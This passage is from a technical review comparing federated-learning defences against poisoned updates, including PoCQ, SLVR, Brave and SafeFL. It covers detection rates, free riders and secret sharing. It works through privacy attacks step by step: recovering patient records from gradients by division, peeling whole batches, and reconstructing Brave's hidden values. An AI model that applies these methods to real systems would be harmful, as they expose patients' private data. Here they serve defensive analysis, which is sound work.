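Detecting attacks can't explain the whole difference between the schemes either. With $\alpha=0.1$ and no attackers, plain averaging reached 27.0% and PoCQ 73.4%. Abed and colleagues attribute the gap to PoCQ filtering out poor updates from honest clients. It could also be due to how PoCQ weights the updates, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

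#### Precision and recall

Abed and colleagues claim that the revised version improves detection over rival schemes by 49% per update with non-IID data, 206% per update with IID data, and 106% per client with non-IID data. These are relative gains, so they depend heavily on how badly the rivals did. A gain of 206% means that the score is 3.06 times as high, so if the measure can't exceed 100%, the rival scored at most 33%. By the same reasoning, the rivals scored at most 67% where the gain was 49%, and at most 49% where it was 106%.

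The earlier version gives counts, which are easier to interpret. Across three datasets and three ways of dividing each, there were 36 malicious and 144 honest clients:

| Scheme | Attackers banned | Honest clients banned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoCQ | 36 of 36 | 9 of 144 | 80% | 100% |
| VBFL | 36 of 36 | 43 of 144 | 46% | 100% |
| LBFL | 28 of 36 | 62 of 144 | 31% | 78% |

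Recall is the share of attackers that a scheme caught. PoCQ's precision was 34 percentage points higher than VBFL's, a relative increase of 76%, but one in five of the clients it banned was honest. The paper associates these mistakes with the most uneven data. If all nine mistaken bans occurred at $\alpha=0.1$, PoCQ banned nearly a fifth of the honest clients in that setting.

If only one client in 100 were malicious and PoCQ made mistakes at the same rates, its precision would be about 14%.

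Abed and colleagues ran VBFL and LBFL themselves, loosening both schemes' settings for non-IID data, on which neither is claimed to work. On MNIST, their version of VBFL kept at least 94.5% accuracy under attack, compared with the 87% Chen and colleagues had reported from their own experiment. The experiments differed, but the result gives no sign that Abed and colleagues weakened VBFL. An independent comparison on tissue images would still be more convincing.

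#### Informed attacks and the limit of one half

The revised version was tested against five poisoning attacks on PathMNIST, including some that use knowledge of the honest updates. PoCQ detected these informed attacks poorly, because the attacker can keep its update within the normal range. With four attackers among 20 clients, the informed attacks did less damage than PoCQ's mistaken rejection of honest updates, but their damage grows with the number of attackers.

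Sign reversal becomes dangerous when the attackers can move the median. If the committee's reference consists of two honest values of 1 and three reversed values of −1, the median is −1 and the honest updates appear to point the wrong way. PoCQ then starts suspending honest clients, which increases the attackers' share of the remaining clients. In the experiments, it failed somewhere between eight and ten attackers out of 20. Abed and colleagues note that larger committees don't help once attackers make up half of the network, since a larger sample only reflects their share more accurately. Tolerating more attackers than that requires a reference they can't influence, such as the clean dataset in FLTrust.

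#### The time that checking takes

The check takes 125 milliseconds per committee member per round, compared with 253 and 1,530 milliseconds for the two rival blockchain schemes. It calculates norms and cosines in one pass through the parameters, while VBFL and LBFL both involve additional training. The full protocol adds about 8% overhead to a training round.

The earlier version reported much longer times per round, at 570.5 seconds for PoCQ, 724.7 for LBFL and 952.5 for VBFL. Comparing the lengths of a few small models can't take nine minutes, so those measurements must have included other work, possibly the training itself. The revision reports times with and without local training, which makes the comparison much more useful.

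### False accusations and copied updates

The table below shows what recomputation adds to a simple majority vote by a committee of five. The second column gives the chance that liars outnumber honest members on an honest client's committee if the members are drawn at random from the other 19 clients. The other columns show what happened in the PoCQ experiments, where the liars trained honestly but falsely accused others.

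| Liars among 20 clients | Liars control a committee of five | Liars removed by PoCQ | Honest clients removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0% | 3 | 0 | 76.65% |
| 6 | 15.1% | 6 | 0 | 76.77% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 9 | 0 | 75.80% |

Accuracy without an attack was 77.59%, so even nine liars did little harm. With a simple majority vote, they could have rejected more than two fifths of the sound updates. PoCQ's resistance to these liars is its most convincing result, and none of the schemes in the earlier sections has a comparable way to prove that a checker lied. But PoCQ caught them because their votes contradicted the published norms, so we can't infer from this result how it would cope with liars who attack only the direction test.

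PoCQ did worse when four clients using an informed poisoning attack joined the six liars. It removed all six liars but none of the poisoners, and suspended four of the ten honest clients. That left six honest clients and four poisoners, so the poisoners' share doubled from 20% to 40%. Accuracy fell to 67.72%. Removing proven liars helped, but it also left fewer clients to outvote the poisoners that PoCQ couldn't identify.

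Abed and colleagues also tested free riders, clients that want the finished model without doing any training. Four clients either resubmitted an old update or copied another client's current one:

| What the free riders sent | Caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An exact old update | 4 of 4 | 77.15% |
| An exact copy | 4 of 4 | 77.65% |
| A slightly altered old update | 2 of 4 | 74.93% |
| A slightly altered copy | 0 of 4 | 77.20% |

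The hash catches exact duplicates, but changing one parameter in the tenth decimal place produces a new hash. PoCQ also rejects updates that are too small to come from real training, which catches some altered old updates. This check misses an altered copy of another client's current update, because the copy has a normal size and direction. Requiring all clients to commit before anyone discloses an update might help, since a free rider would then have nothing current to copy unless another client leaked its update.

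The altered copies hardly affected accuracy because they were nearly identical to good updates. But they gave the copied clients' data extra influence, and the free riders got a model they hadn't helped to train. A test of whether an update looks normal can't show that its sender trained it.

### The price of evidence that others can check

PoCQ gives up direct evidence of harm in exchange for evidence that others can check. A VBFL validator can notice that an update makes the model worse on the validator's own patients, even if the update has a normal size and direction, but other validators cannot confirm this. A PoCQ committee can demonstrate that an update is unusual, but not that it is harmful. The committee may also miss a backdoor that requires only a small, ordinary-looking change.

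PoCQ also exposes more than one might expect from its small committees. Its ledger contains only hashes and norms, whereas VBFL puts the updates themselves in blocks that every device downloads. But PoCQ's committees still receive complete individual updates, and so must whoever combines them, unless the scheme adds secure aggregation. If random committees of five change every round, a given client sees a particular other client's update in 26% of rounds. After ten rounds, it has about a 95% chance of having seen at least one of that client's updates.

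## What updates reveal to checkers, and how SLVR hides them

FedReview and PoCQ give checkers complete individual updates. How much a curious checker can learn from an update depends on the model and how the client trained it. In the worst case, the checker can recover a training record by simple division.

### Recovering a record by division

Consider one neuron in the first layer of a model that predicts a disease. It multiplies a patient's age, blood pressure and smoking status by three weights and adds a fourth parameter, the bias:

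$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + b$$

Training changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, which measures how fast the loss $L$ changes with that parameter. If $c$ is the gradient with respect to $z$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = c\,x_k, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = c$$

Dividing a weight's gradient by the bias's gradient therefore returns the input $x_k$.

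Suppose a client trains on one patient, a 62-year-old smoker with a blood pressure of 140, and $c$ is −0.3. The gradients are −18.6, −42 and −0.3 for the weights and −0.3 for the bias. After one training step with a learning rate of 0.01, the update is 0.186, 0.42, 0.003 and 0.003. A checker who divides the first three numbers by the fourth gets 62, 140 and 1. The checker doesn't need to know $c$ or the learning rate, because both cancel out.

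With two patients, the gradients add up and the division returns a blend of the two records. If the second patient is 30 years old and has a $c$ of −0.1, the calculated age is $(0.3\times62+0.1\times30)/0.4=54$. However, many networks use neurons that switch off for some inputs, and a record adds nothing to the gradients of a neuron that is off for it. If only one record in the batch switches a neuron on, dividing that neuron's gradients still recovers the record exactly.

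*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) uses such neurons to recover whole batches. Suppose one neuron responds only to patient A's record, another to A's and B's, and a third to A's, B's and C's. The attacker recovers A's record from the first neuron, calculates what it contributed to the other gradients, and subtracts that contribution. The attacker can then recover B's record from the second neuron and, after subtracting B's contribution, C's from the third. To calculate a contribution, the attacker runs the recovered record through its own copy of the model with each possible label. Only the correct label reproduces the observed gradient, so this step also confirms that the record is genuine.

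An attacker who only observed the gradients recovered 94 to 100% of the pictures in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the network had two layers and random initial weights, the client took a single training step, and the calculations used 64-bit numbers, which are more precise than those in most training.

In this research the attacker is usually the server. A checker who has the global model and a client's individual update can run the same passive attacks, but not active ones, in which a malicious server alters the model before sending it out so that the updates leak more. *ARES* (2026) describes several active attacks, including LOKI, which targets systems with secure aggregation.

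### Where reconstruction fails

Division works only if the network starts with a fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives the whole input. Most image models start differently, so attackers usually search for the image instead. They start with random noise, calculate the gradient it would produce, and keep adjusting the image to bring that gradient closer to the observed one, $g$:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x\ d\big(\nabla L(x, y),\, g\big)$$

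Here $y$ is the label and $d$ measures the distance between two gradients.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, made this search as easy as they could by using one image per batch and a known label. The attack still recovered an image with recognisable structure from only one of five modern ImageNet models, Swin-T, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that result to noise. It recovered faint traces of colour from two other models and almost nothing from the remaining two. Three object detectors also resisted the attack when trained in the normal way.

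Small design choices greatly affected how much leaked. One version of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, leaked recognisable pictures from batches of 16 small CIFAR-10 images, but another with the same number of layers and parameters did not, because its operations were in a different order.

These results are reassuring about large modern image models, but Valadi and colleagues tested only one target per setting and excluded attackers who have a generative model of images like the client's. Most of the researchers work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software. They warn that medical imaging often uses small networks and low-resolution images, which resemble the setups they found vulnerable.

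*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) likewise found that reconstructions become less accurate with larger batches, higher resolution and better-trained models. Doubling the resolution hindered the attack more than doubling the batch size. However, *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that recover text, work on large batches, or combine what leaks over several rounds. Attacks that combine rounds matter for peer checking because a checker may see the same client's updates many times.

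It is less clear what happens when clients take several training steps before sending an update, as they normally do. Both Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi and Valadi and colleagues tested a single step. For the linear layer, we can work out part of the answer. If a client repeatedly trains on one record $x$ by plain gradient descent, with learning rate $\eta$, the changes to the weights and bias are

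$$\Delta w = -\eta\sum_t c_t\,x, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta\sum_t c_t$$

and their ratio is still $x$. With many records, a neuron would have to respond to the same single record at every step. Subtraction also becomes harder, because each record's contribution depends on intermediate models that the checker never sees. But this isn't a guarantee of safety. Valadi and colleagues cite work by Dimitrov and colleagues from 2022 that recovered data after several passes of local training.

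This uncertainty has practical consequences. Two Swedish healthcare providers piloted federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that their model weights might contain sensitive information that an attacker could reconstruct, though with difficulty. According to Valadi and colleagues, the providers therefore did not extend the project.

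### Membership inference

An attacker who already has a record may be able to tell whether a client trained on it, without reconstructing any data. This is called membership inference. Models usually fit their training records better than other records, so an unusually low loss suggests membership. Suppose a checker has a patient's record and an update from a cancer clinic. Adding the update to the global model reduces the loss on that record from 0.9 to 0.2, but for similar patients it only falls to 0.7. The clinic probably trained on the record, which suggests that the patient has cancer. FedReview's reviewers already calculate losses on records of their own choosing, so the attack needs no additional access. Secure aggregation makes it harder to link a record to a particular client, but Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that it doesn't prevent membership inference, and that systems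 therefore usually combine it with differential privacy.

### What each checker sees

The four earlier schemes differ mainly in whether a checker can isolate one client's update:

| Scheme | What a checker receives | Clients behind each update it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Client-side cross-validation | Averages of small groups of updates, with added noise | 5 in the experiments |
| BaFFLe | The new global model and the last 21 accepted ones | 10 in the experiments |
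| FedReview | Every individual update in the round | 1 |
| PoCQ | The individual updates of the clients it checks | 1 |

A BaFFLe voter can subtract one accepted global model from the next to get that round's combined update.

Averaging doesn't necessarily stop reconstruction. If five clients each take one training step on 25 records, the average of their updates is the same as a single update computed from all 125. Under the conditions of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's experiment, which favoured the attacker, an attacker could recover most of those records but not tell which client they came from. The noise in client-side cross-validation should make this much harder, because their attack depends on exact matches.

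### Splitting numbers into secret shares

In *SLVR*, Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) proposed testing each client's update on other clients' data without showing the checkers anything. The tests use secure multi-party computation, which divides the work among several computers.

The basic tool is additive secret sharing, which splits a number into random pieces that add up to it. The arithmetic wraps around at some fixed number, as a clock does at 12. Take 101 for this example. To share the number 37 among three computers, a client picks two random numbers, 58 and 90, and chooses the third so that the total is right:

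$$58 + 90 + 91 = 239 = 2\times101 + 37$$

Someone who knows only the shares 58 and 90 learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret from 0 to 100 has a third share that fits.

The computers can add secrets without revealing them. Suppose another client shares the number 20 as 14, 77 and 30. Each computer adds the two shares it holds:

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Total |
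|---|---|---|---|---|
| First secret | 58 | 90 | 91 | 37 |
| Second secret | 14 | 77 | 30 | 20 |
| Sum | 72 | 66 | 20 | 57 |

Adding many updates in this way is a form of secure aggregation. Running a model also involves multiplication, which is harder because it requires multiplying shares held on different computers, such as $58\times77$. SLVR's implementation therefore gives each computer two of the three shares. Computer 1 holds the first and second, computer 2 the second and third, and computer 3 the third and first. For each of the nine products, at least one computer then has both of the shares it needs. If the computers divide the work evenly, their totals are 74, 73 and 88, which add up to 33 after wrapping around. This is correct because $37\times20=740=7\times101+33$. The computers mask these totals with random numbers before exchanging them, and can then continue the calculation.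 However, any two of the three computers can now reconstruct a secret.

### A round of SLVR

The computers form a committee. They might be servers run by separate organisations, or clients chosen for the task. Let $n$ be the number of clients and $f$ the number assumed to be malicious. A round works like this:

1. Each client trains the global model. It splits its update and a small random sample of its training records into shares and sends these to the committee.
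2. For each client, the committee draws $2f+1$ clients at random as checkers. They contribute only their sample records.
3. The committee runs the client's model and the previous global model on each checker's records, with everything still in shares. The score is the gain in accuracy.
4. It drops the $f/2$ highest and $f/2$ lowest scores and averages the other $f+1$.
5. It ranks the clients by their averages. The best $n-f$ get a weight of 1 and the others get 0. An update also gets 0 if its norm is too far above the median.
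6. It multiplies each update by its weight, adds the results, and reveals only the total.

In symbols, if client $i$'s model is $w_i$, the previous global model is $w$ and checker $j$'s sample is $D_j$, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \text{acc}(w_i, D_j) - \text{acc}(w, D_j)$$

With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, 21 checkers supply data for each update, and the committee averages the middle 11 scores. The weight given to each update is also secret. The committee removes an update by multiplying it by a weight of zero, which produces random-looking shares that add up to zero, so its members can't tell whose update they have removed.

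The ranking removes $f$ updates in every round, whether or not anybody attacks. If $f$ is 10 and all 100 clients are honest, the false positive rate is at least 10%. If more than $f$ updates are poisoned, some must pass the ranking.

### Accuracy under attack

Choi and colleagues tested the scheme with 100 clients and moderately uneven data. They used LeNet-5, a network with 60,000 parameters, for MNIST and pictures of clothing. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), they used a network with 11 million parameters, which they call ResNet-18 in most places and ResNet-20 in the results.

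SLVR was compared with four rules that other secure systems use or could use. Two reject an update whose norm exceeds a limit, which one sets from the clients' previous updates and the other from public data. The third, norm ball, rejects updates too far from a reference update, and the fourth compares directions using the cosine. Three of the rules relied on 10,000 public examples, which SLVR didn't need.

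Most of the defences did about equally well against random noise, flipped labels and reversed updates, though SLVR was sometimes worse. On SVHN with random noise, it reached 86.8%, compared with 92.1% for the best other defence.

The differences were much larger with an adaptive attack, in which the attackers push against the direction of honest training as far as they think the defence will allow. These are the accuracies after 500 rounds with 10% malicious clients:

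| Defence | MNIST | Clothing | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm limit from clients' updates | 88.3% | 70.9% | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| Norm limit from public data | 45.4% | 58.3% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| Norm ball | 96.5% | 79.8% | 30.8% | 29.1% |
| Cosine | 86.3% | 71.4% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| SLVR, accuracy score | 97.4% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 73.3% |
| SLVR, confidence score | 97.0% | 83.2% | 85.5% | 73.5% |

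Choi and colleagues claim that SLVR achieves a gain of "up to 50%" on CIFAR-10. That figure is in percentage points and depends on which competing method SLVR is compared with. SLVR was 44 points ahead of the best one and 61 points ahead of the worst. On MNIST, it beat the best competing method by less than one point.

The last row replaces accuracy with the average probability that a model assigns to its top answer. This takes less computation but doesn't use the correct labels, so a model that assigns high probability to wrong answers would score well. The adaptive attack did not exploit this, because it selected poisoned updates by their accuracy.

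#### Checkers with malicious data

A malicious client can also send the committee dishonest validation data, such as pictures of green cars labelled as birds. A model with the matching backdoor would match every label and the previous global model would match none, so the backdoored model would get a perfect score of 1. Nobody can inspect the pictures, because the committee holds only shares of them.

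To simulate the worst case, Choi and colleagues let malicious checkers set their scores directly, giving 1 to every malicious client and −1 to every honest one. They proved that no other way of manipulating the scores would help the attackers more. Real attackers would struggle to produce these scores, because each checker has to test every client with the same data.

Dropping extreme scores doesn't remove all such lies. With 21 checkers, the committee drops the five highest scores, so if six checkers are malicious, one score of 1 remains. If the honest checkers all measure a change in accuracy of $d$, the client's average is

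$$\frac{1 + 10d}{11}$$

A poisoned update that lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points then gets the same score as one that changes nothing. If the committee draws its 21 checkers from all 100 clients, ten of whom are malicious, it will include six or more malicious checkers only about 0.5% of the time. With 20 malicious clients, the committee uses 41 checkers and drops the ten highest scores, and about 12% of draws include more than ten malicious checkers.

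The experiments included these unlucky draws. With 20% of clients malicious, SLVR's worst accuracy after 1,000 rounds was still 97% on MNIST, 87% on clothing, 83% on SVHN and 72% on CIFAR-10.

However, the attackers were more cautious than they needed to be. They used a poisoned update only if its accuracy on their own data would put it in the top half of honest models, although SLVR accepted the top 90% when a tenth of the clients were malicious. A less cautious attacker might do more damage, particularly when also using false scores. Choi and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the scheme's robustness, but this is true only for manipulated scores, not for the choice of poisoned updates.

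All the attacks aimed to reduce overall accuracy. A backdoor that leaves ordinary answers unchanged would barely affect an honest checker's score, as in FedReview.

### When the clients' data change

Choi and colleagues also tested what happens when new kinds of data arrive. They started with 100 clients training on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Every 100 or 250 rounds, either 20 of them switched to SVHN or 20 new clients with SVHN data joined. SVHN also contains the digits 0 to 9, but in photographs of house numbers, which look very different from handwriting.

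The norm-based defences rejected every update from the SVHN clients because those updates were larger than the limits derived from MNIST. SLVR kept improving on the combined test data. Its validation data come from the clients and so change when the clients' data do.

The ranking rule may also have helped. If SLVR accepts 90 of 100 updates, at least ten of the 20 SVHN updates must pass the ranking, however badly they do on the other clients' handwriting. Choi and colleagues switched off SLVR's norm limit for this test and describe no attackers, so the test doesn't show that SLVR can adapt to new data and resist attacks at the same time.

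### Running time and traffic

The secure calculations are slow. Choi and colleagues timed them using ten validation records per checker and three computing nodes simulated on one laptop. They simulated a fast network with a 1-millisecond delay and a slow one with a 20-millisecond delay.

| Model and clients | Norm check, fast / slow network | Accuracy check, fast / slow network | Data sent, norm / accuracy check |
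|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, 10 clients | 1.2 s / 6.7 s | 13 s / 110 s | 26 MB / 42 MB |
| LeNet-5, 20 clients | 1.8 s / 8.9 s | 20 s / 175 s | 84 MB / 70 MB |
| ResNet-18, 10 clients | 207 s / 419 s | 262 s / 2,085 s | 4.8 GB / 2.0 GB |
| ResNet-18, 20 clients | 370 s / 818 s | 429 s / 3,471 s | 9.6 GB / 2.2 GB |

Ranking the clients added less than 3 seconds on the fast network and about 23 on the slow one. The confidence score took roughly half as long to compute as accuracy, because accuracy also requires running the previous global model.

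The times for the accuracy check appear to cover only one client's update. When the number of clients doubles from ten to 20, the number of checkers per update rises from three to five, so the number of tests in a full round rises from 30 to 100. But the times increase by only about two thirds, which matches the increase in checkers per update. If the times do cover one update, checking all ten clients' updates one after another with ResNet-18 would take about 44 minutes per round on the fast network and nearly six hours on the slow one. Choi and colleagues point out that the tests can run in parallel, which would shorten this on better hardware.

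With 100 clients, each update has 21 checkers. By the same reasoning, even the small LeNet-5 would need about two and a half hours per round if the tests ran one at a time. The 500-round accuracy experiments presumably applied SLVR's rules to ordinary, unshared updates. The timings support using the scheme for small models, or for a few organisations that can wait for slow rounds.

Ten records per checker is also very few, because one more correct answer raises a checker's accuracy by ten percentage points. Averaging over several checkers reduces this noise, but with ten clients, only three checkers judge each update, using 30 records in total. Choi and colleagues don't state how many records they used in the accuracy experiments, so those may have used larger samples.

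### What SLVR still exposes

SLVR's privacy guarantee requires an honest majority on the committee. With three nodes, any two that collude can reconstruct every update and every validation record. This exposes more than the four earlier schemes did, where a checker had at most a model from which it might infer something about the records. If each client submits ten new records each round, two colluding nodes could collect 1,000 from every client in 100 rounds.

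The choice of committee therefore matters a great deal. If 10% of clients are malicious, a committee of three clients drawn at random has a 2.8% chance of including at least two malicious ones. With a new committee every round, the chance of this happening at least once in 100 rounds is 94%. A committee of independent organisations with separate legal duties seems safer, although they could still collude. Choi and colleagues leave changing the committee to future work.

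Nodes may also disobey the protocol, not just try to learn private data. SLVR can use versions of the calculation that detect this and stop, so a node can't secretly alter the result but can prevent the round from finishing. The timings are for a less demanding version that assumes all nodes follow the protocol.

The protocol also doesn't limit what participants can infer from the new global model. Every participant receives the model and can run membership inference on it. Choi and colleagues exclude this risk from their guarantee and suggest adding differential privacy.

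SLVR can't identify attackers. Unlike BaFFLe, it can remove one poisoned update and keep the other clients' updates, but nobody learns which update it removed, so the attacker can try again in every round. A hospital with unusual patients could also have its update rejected every time without anybody noticing, including the hospital. The committee could reveal the weights instead, but that would expose honest clients with unusual data along with the attackers.

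### Simpler private checks: RoFL, EIFFeL and Brave

Some systems avoid sharing validation data by having each client prove something about its own update. In RoFL (Lycklama et al., 2023), a client uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update stays within a size limit. EIFFeL (Chowdhury et al., 2022) supports a wider range of checks but relies on public data to set the limits. Both work with a single server, so they don't need a committee with an honest majority.

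Like PoCQ's norm check, a size limit doesn't catch reversed updates. In the adaptive attack on the norm limits, malicious clients sent updates that pointed the wrong way and were just small enough to pass. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 22% with a RoFL-style limit and 12% with an EIFFeL-style one. Choi and colleagues got these figures by testing their own versions of the rules, not the original systems.

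Proving more about an update than that it stays within a simple limit soon requires a lot of computation. According to *SoK*, a 2026 survey of such systems by Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, methods for proving that a server combined the updates correctly are fairly mature, but proofs of the training itself remain computationally demanding and rarely scale to modern models.

*Brave* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a private check for networks without a server. As in PoCQ, each client first publishes a commitment. The clients then compare their models one parameter at a time and calculate a trimmed mean, leaving out the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values. Brave requires more than $3f+2$ clients, so ten can withstand two attackers. Xu and colleagues report accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 close to that of training without attackers. The scheme needs no validation data, but like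 any trimmed mean it discards unusual values even when they come from honest clients.

Brave's privacy looks weaker than Xu and colleagues claim. To compare two clients' values, Brave adds the same secret number to both and shows the results to the other clients. If the values are 2 and 3 and the secret number is 110, the other clients see 112 and 113. They learn whose value is larger and also that the two values differ by exactly 1.

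These differences are enough to recover the values once the new global model arrives. Suppose six clients take part and $f$ is 1. Clients 1 to 5 have the values 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, and client 6, who is curious, has the value 4. From the comparisons, client 6 knows that the others' values are $v$, $v+1$, $v+3$, $v+4$ and $v+7$, but not what $v$ is. Brave drops the 2 and the 9, and the average of the remaining four values is 4.5. Client 6 can therefore write

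$$4 + (v+1) + (v+3) + (v+4) = 4\times4.5 = 18$$

which gives $v=2$ and hence everybody's value. By repeating this for every parameter, client 6 can reconstruct all the other clients' models, and then has as much information about them as a FedReview reviewer.

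## How well peer checking detects attackers

Hiding updates from the checkers, as SLVR does, is worthwhile only if the checks still stop attackers. These are the main results for the five schemes:

| Scheme | What it flags | Attacks tested | Malicious clients | Clients' data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client-side cross-validation | A group of updates | Relabelled classes, backdoors | One poisoned group in ten | IID and non-IID | Backdoor success fell to about 15% after one report |
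| BaFFLe | A whole round | Backdoors, mislabelled classes | One client | Moderately non-IID | No attacks missed, 2.1–2.9% of sound rounds rejected (CIFAR-10) |
| FedReview | One update | Enlarged, reversed updates | 20% | Mostly similar | Final accuracy 2–6 points below training without an attack |
| PoCQ (earlier version) | One update, then its sender | Random noise | 20% | Non-IID to varying degrees | 36 of 36 attackers banned, and 9 of 144 honest clients |
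| SLVR | One update, in secret | Noise, flipped labels, reversed updates, adaptive attack | 10% | Moderately non-IID | 73.3% final accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the adaptive attack |

The schemes can't be ranked fairly by the last column because its entries measure different things. Each BaFFLe error is one misjudged round, while each PoCQ error is a client wrongly banned for the rest of training. The FedReview and SLVR papers give only the final model's accuracy, which depends on much more than detection. FedReview reached 84.6% on CIFAR-10, 11 points more than SLVR, but much of that gap is unrelated to checking, since SLVR's network reached only about 78% even under mild attacks.

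A model can also end up accurate even if nobody identified the attackers. When Choi and colleagues had 10% of clients flip their labels on MNIST, all the defences they tested reached 96% to 99% accuracy. The attack was too weak for final accuracy to show which defences had removed the right updates. Abed and colleagues did not give detection scores for Krum, the median or the trimmed mean, because these rules limit the influence of unusual updates without deciding who is malicious.

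Tests of several schemes under the same conditions would be more informative. Rieger and colleagues tested client-side cross-validation, and Abed and colleagues compared PoCQ with VBFL and LBFL, but both groups were promoting a competing method. Abed and colleagues also left out T-BFL, in which every client tests its peers on the same public dataset, because they thought hospitals couldn't be expected to have one. Two 2025 papers on server-side detectors include no peer-checking schemes in their comparisons. *GShield* compares its method with four other defences, and *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares its method, SafeFL, with ten, including the same four.

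### Why most alarms can be false

BaFFLe has the clearest error rates, so we can work out how often its rejections would be correct. Suppose that it rejects 2.9% of sound rounds and misses no attacks, and that one round in 100 is poisoned. In 10,000 rounds, the voters would reject all 100 poisoned rounds and about 287 of the 9,900 sound ones. About one in four rejections (100 of 387) would be correct.

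In general, if a share $p$ of rounds is poisoned, the false positive rate is $a$ and the false negative rate is $b$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a}$$

With no missed attacks, this gives:

| Poisoned rounds | Precision if 2.9% of sound rounds are rejected | Precision if 0.1% are rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 79% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 50% |

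In BaFFLe's main tests, attackers poisoned about one round in ten after voting started, so most of the rejections were probably correct. In a federation that attackers rarely target, a much larger share of the same voters' rejections would be wrong.

If one round in 100 is poisoned, a scheme needs a false positive rate of about 0.11% for nine in ten of its rejections to be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that a scheme has a rate that low would take roughly 2,700 sound rounds without a false alarm. BaFFLe's rates appear to come from about 140 sound rounds per setting.

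A server could also have ten new voters check each rejected round. If their mistakes were independent of the first panel's, both panels would reject only 0.084% of sound rounds, and precision would rise from 26% to 92%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both panels judge the same model, and a sound update that looks unusual to one will often look unusual to the other.

### What each mistake costs

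At a false positive rate of 2.9%, discarding sound rounds means that training takes only about 3% more rounds. Even if only one rejection in four is correct, discarding every rejected round makes sense as long as letting a backdoor in would do more harm than losing about three sound rounds. But expelling the contributors to each rejected round wouldn't make sense, since three times out of four all of them would be innocent.

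If a scheme wrongly flags an honest client in 2% of rounds, independently each time, it has an 87% chance of flagging that client at least once in 100 rounds. Expelling clients after one flag would eventually remove most of the honest ones. Dou and colleagues therefore ignore a flagged client's update only for that round. In the revised version of PoCQ, a client that loses too much reputation is suspended for five rounds the first time, then for 10, 20 and 40 rounds. An honest client suspended four times would miss 75 rounds.

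A low average false positive rate can also hide a serious problem for a few clients. Among 100 honest clients, a rate of 2% could mean that each has its update rejected in one round out of 50, or that the same two are rejected in every round. Repeated rejection is more likely when two hospitals have unusual patients, because their updates will look strange every time. None of the main results in the table shows whether the same honest clients were repeatedly rejected.

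Some detectors flag clients for being in the minority. *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) groups clients by how similar their models are. If there seems to be more than one group, the server divides the clients into two and treats the smaller group as potentially malicious. In a federation of 14 general hospitals and six children's hospitals, the children's hospitals could be flagged even if nobody was attacking.

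Abed and colleagues point out that removing an honest client also removes its data, so the global model permanently loses what that client could have contributed. The loss may barely change overall accuracy. If children make up 2% of the test cases and the model's accuracy on them falls from 80% to 30%, overall accuracy drops by only one percentage point.

The harm from a missed attack depends on the attacker's goal. Honest training can gradually repair a general loss of accuracy, but someone planting a backdoor may need to succeed only once. If a scheme misses 10% of attacks and an attacker can try 20 times, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 88%. Expelling attackers limits the number of attempts, but it requires knowing who they are. BaFFLe and SLVR don't reveal attackers' identities, and FedReview keeps no record of them.

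### Testing updates without the clients' own data

Some schemes test updates on a dataset that everyone trusts, which avoids relying on checkers' private data. *Enhancing Security in Federated Learning through Adaptive Consensus-Based Model Update Validation* (Alsulaimawi, 2024) describes an early scheme of this kind, in which an update was accepted only if a majority of clients voted for it. The vote was meant to stop label flipping.

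However, the published algorithm checks updates without a vote. It adds each update to the global model, uses the resulting model to label a small trusted dataset, and flags the update if the loss is above a threshold. In one example, honest updates have an average loss of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The threshold is three standard deviations above the average, at 0.08, so the algorithm flags a poisoned update with a loss of 0.15.

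According to the paper, every client receives a copy of the trusted dataset. Honest clients who ran this test would all get the same result, so they could outvote liars but wouldn't add evidence about the update. T-BFL's public dataset has the same limitation. Anyone can use it to reproduce a verdict, but the checks no longer draw on the varied data that makes clients useful as checkers.

Alsulaimawi simulated 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, and reported these results:

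| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 90.26% | 85.33% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 2% |
| False negative rate | 8.74% | 10% |

The detection and false negative rates should add up to 100%, but they add up to 99% in one case and 95.3% in another. The paper compares the scheme with two methods that it calls only "Method A" and "Method B", and describes no experiment with dishonest voters. The threshold is supposed to adapt to attacks, but the formula raises it when there are more signs of an attack. Since only updates above the threshold are flagged, this would let more poisoned updates through.

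#### SafeFL's synthetic data

SafeFL doesn't need a trusted dataset because the server makes its own test data:

1. During the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server groups the clients' models by similarity. It averages only the largest group, which it assumes is honest, and saves each resulting global model.
2. It creates 100 artificial examples and adjusts them until training on them reproduces how the global model changed.
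3. In every later round, it calculates each client's loss on these examples.
4. It groups the losses and accepts only the clients in the largest group.

For step 2, the server picks a saved model $w_t$ and trains it for 15 steps on the artificial inputs $X$ with labels $Y$. If the result is $\hat{w}$, the server looks for

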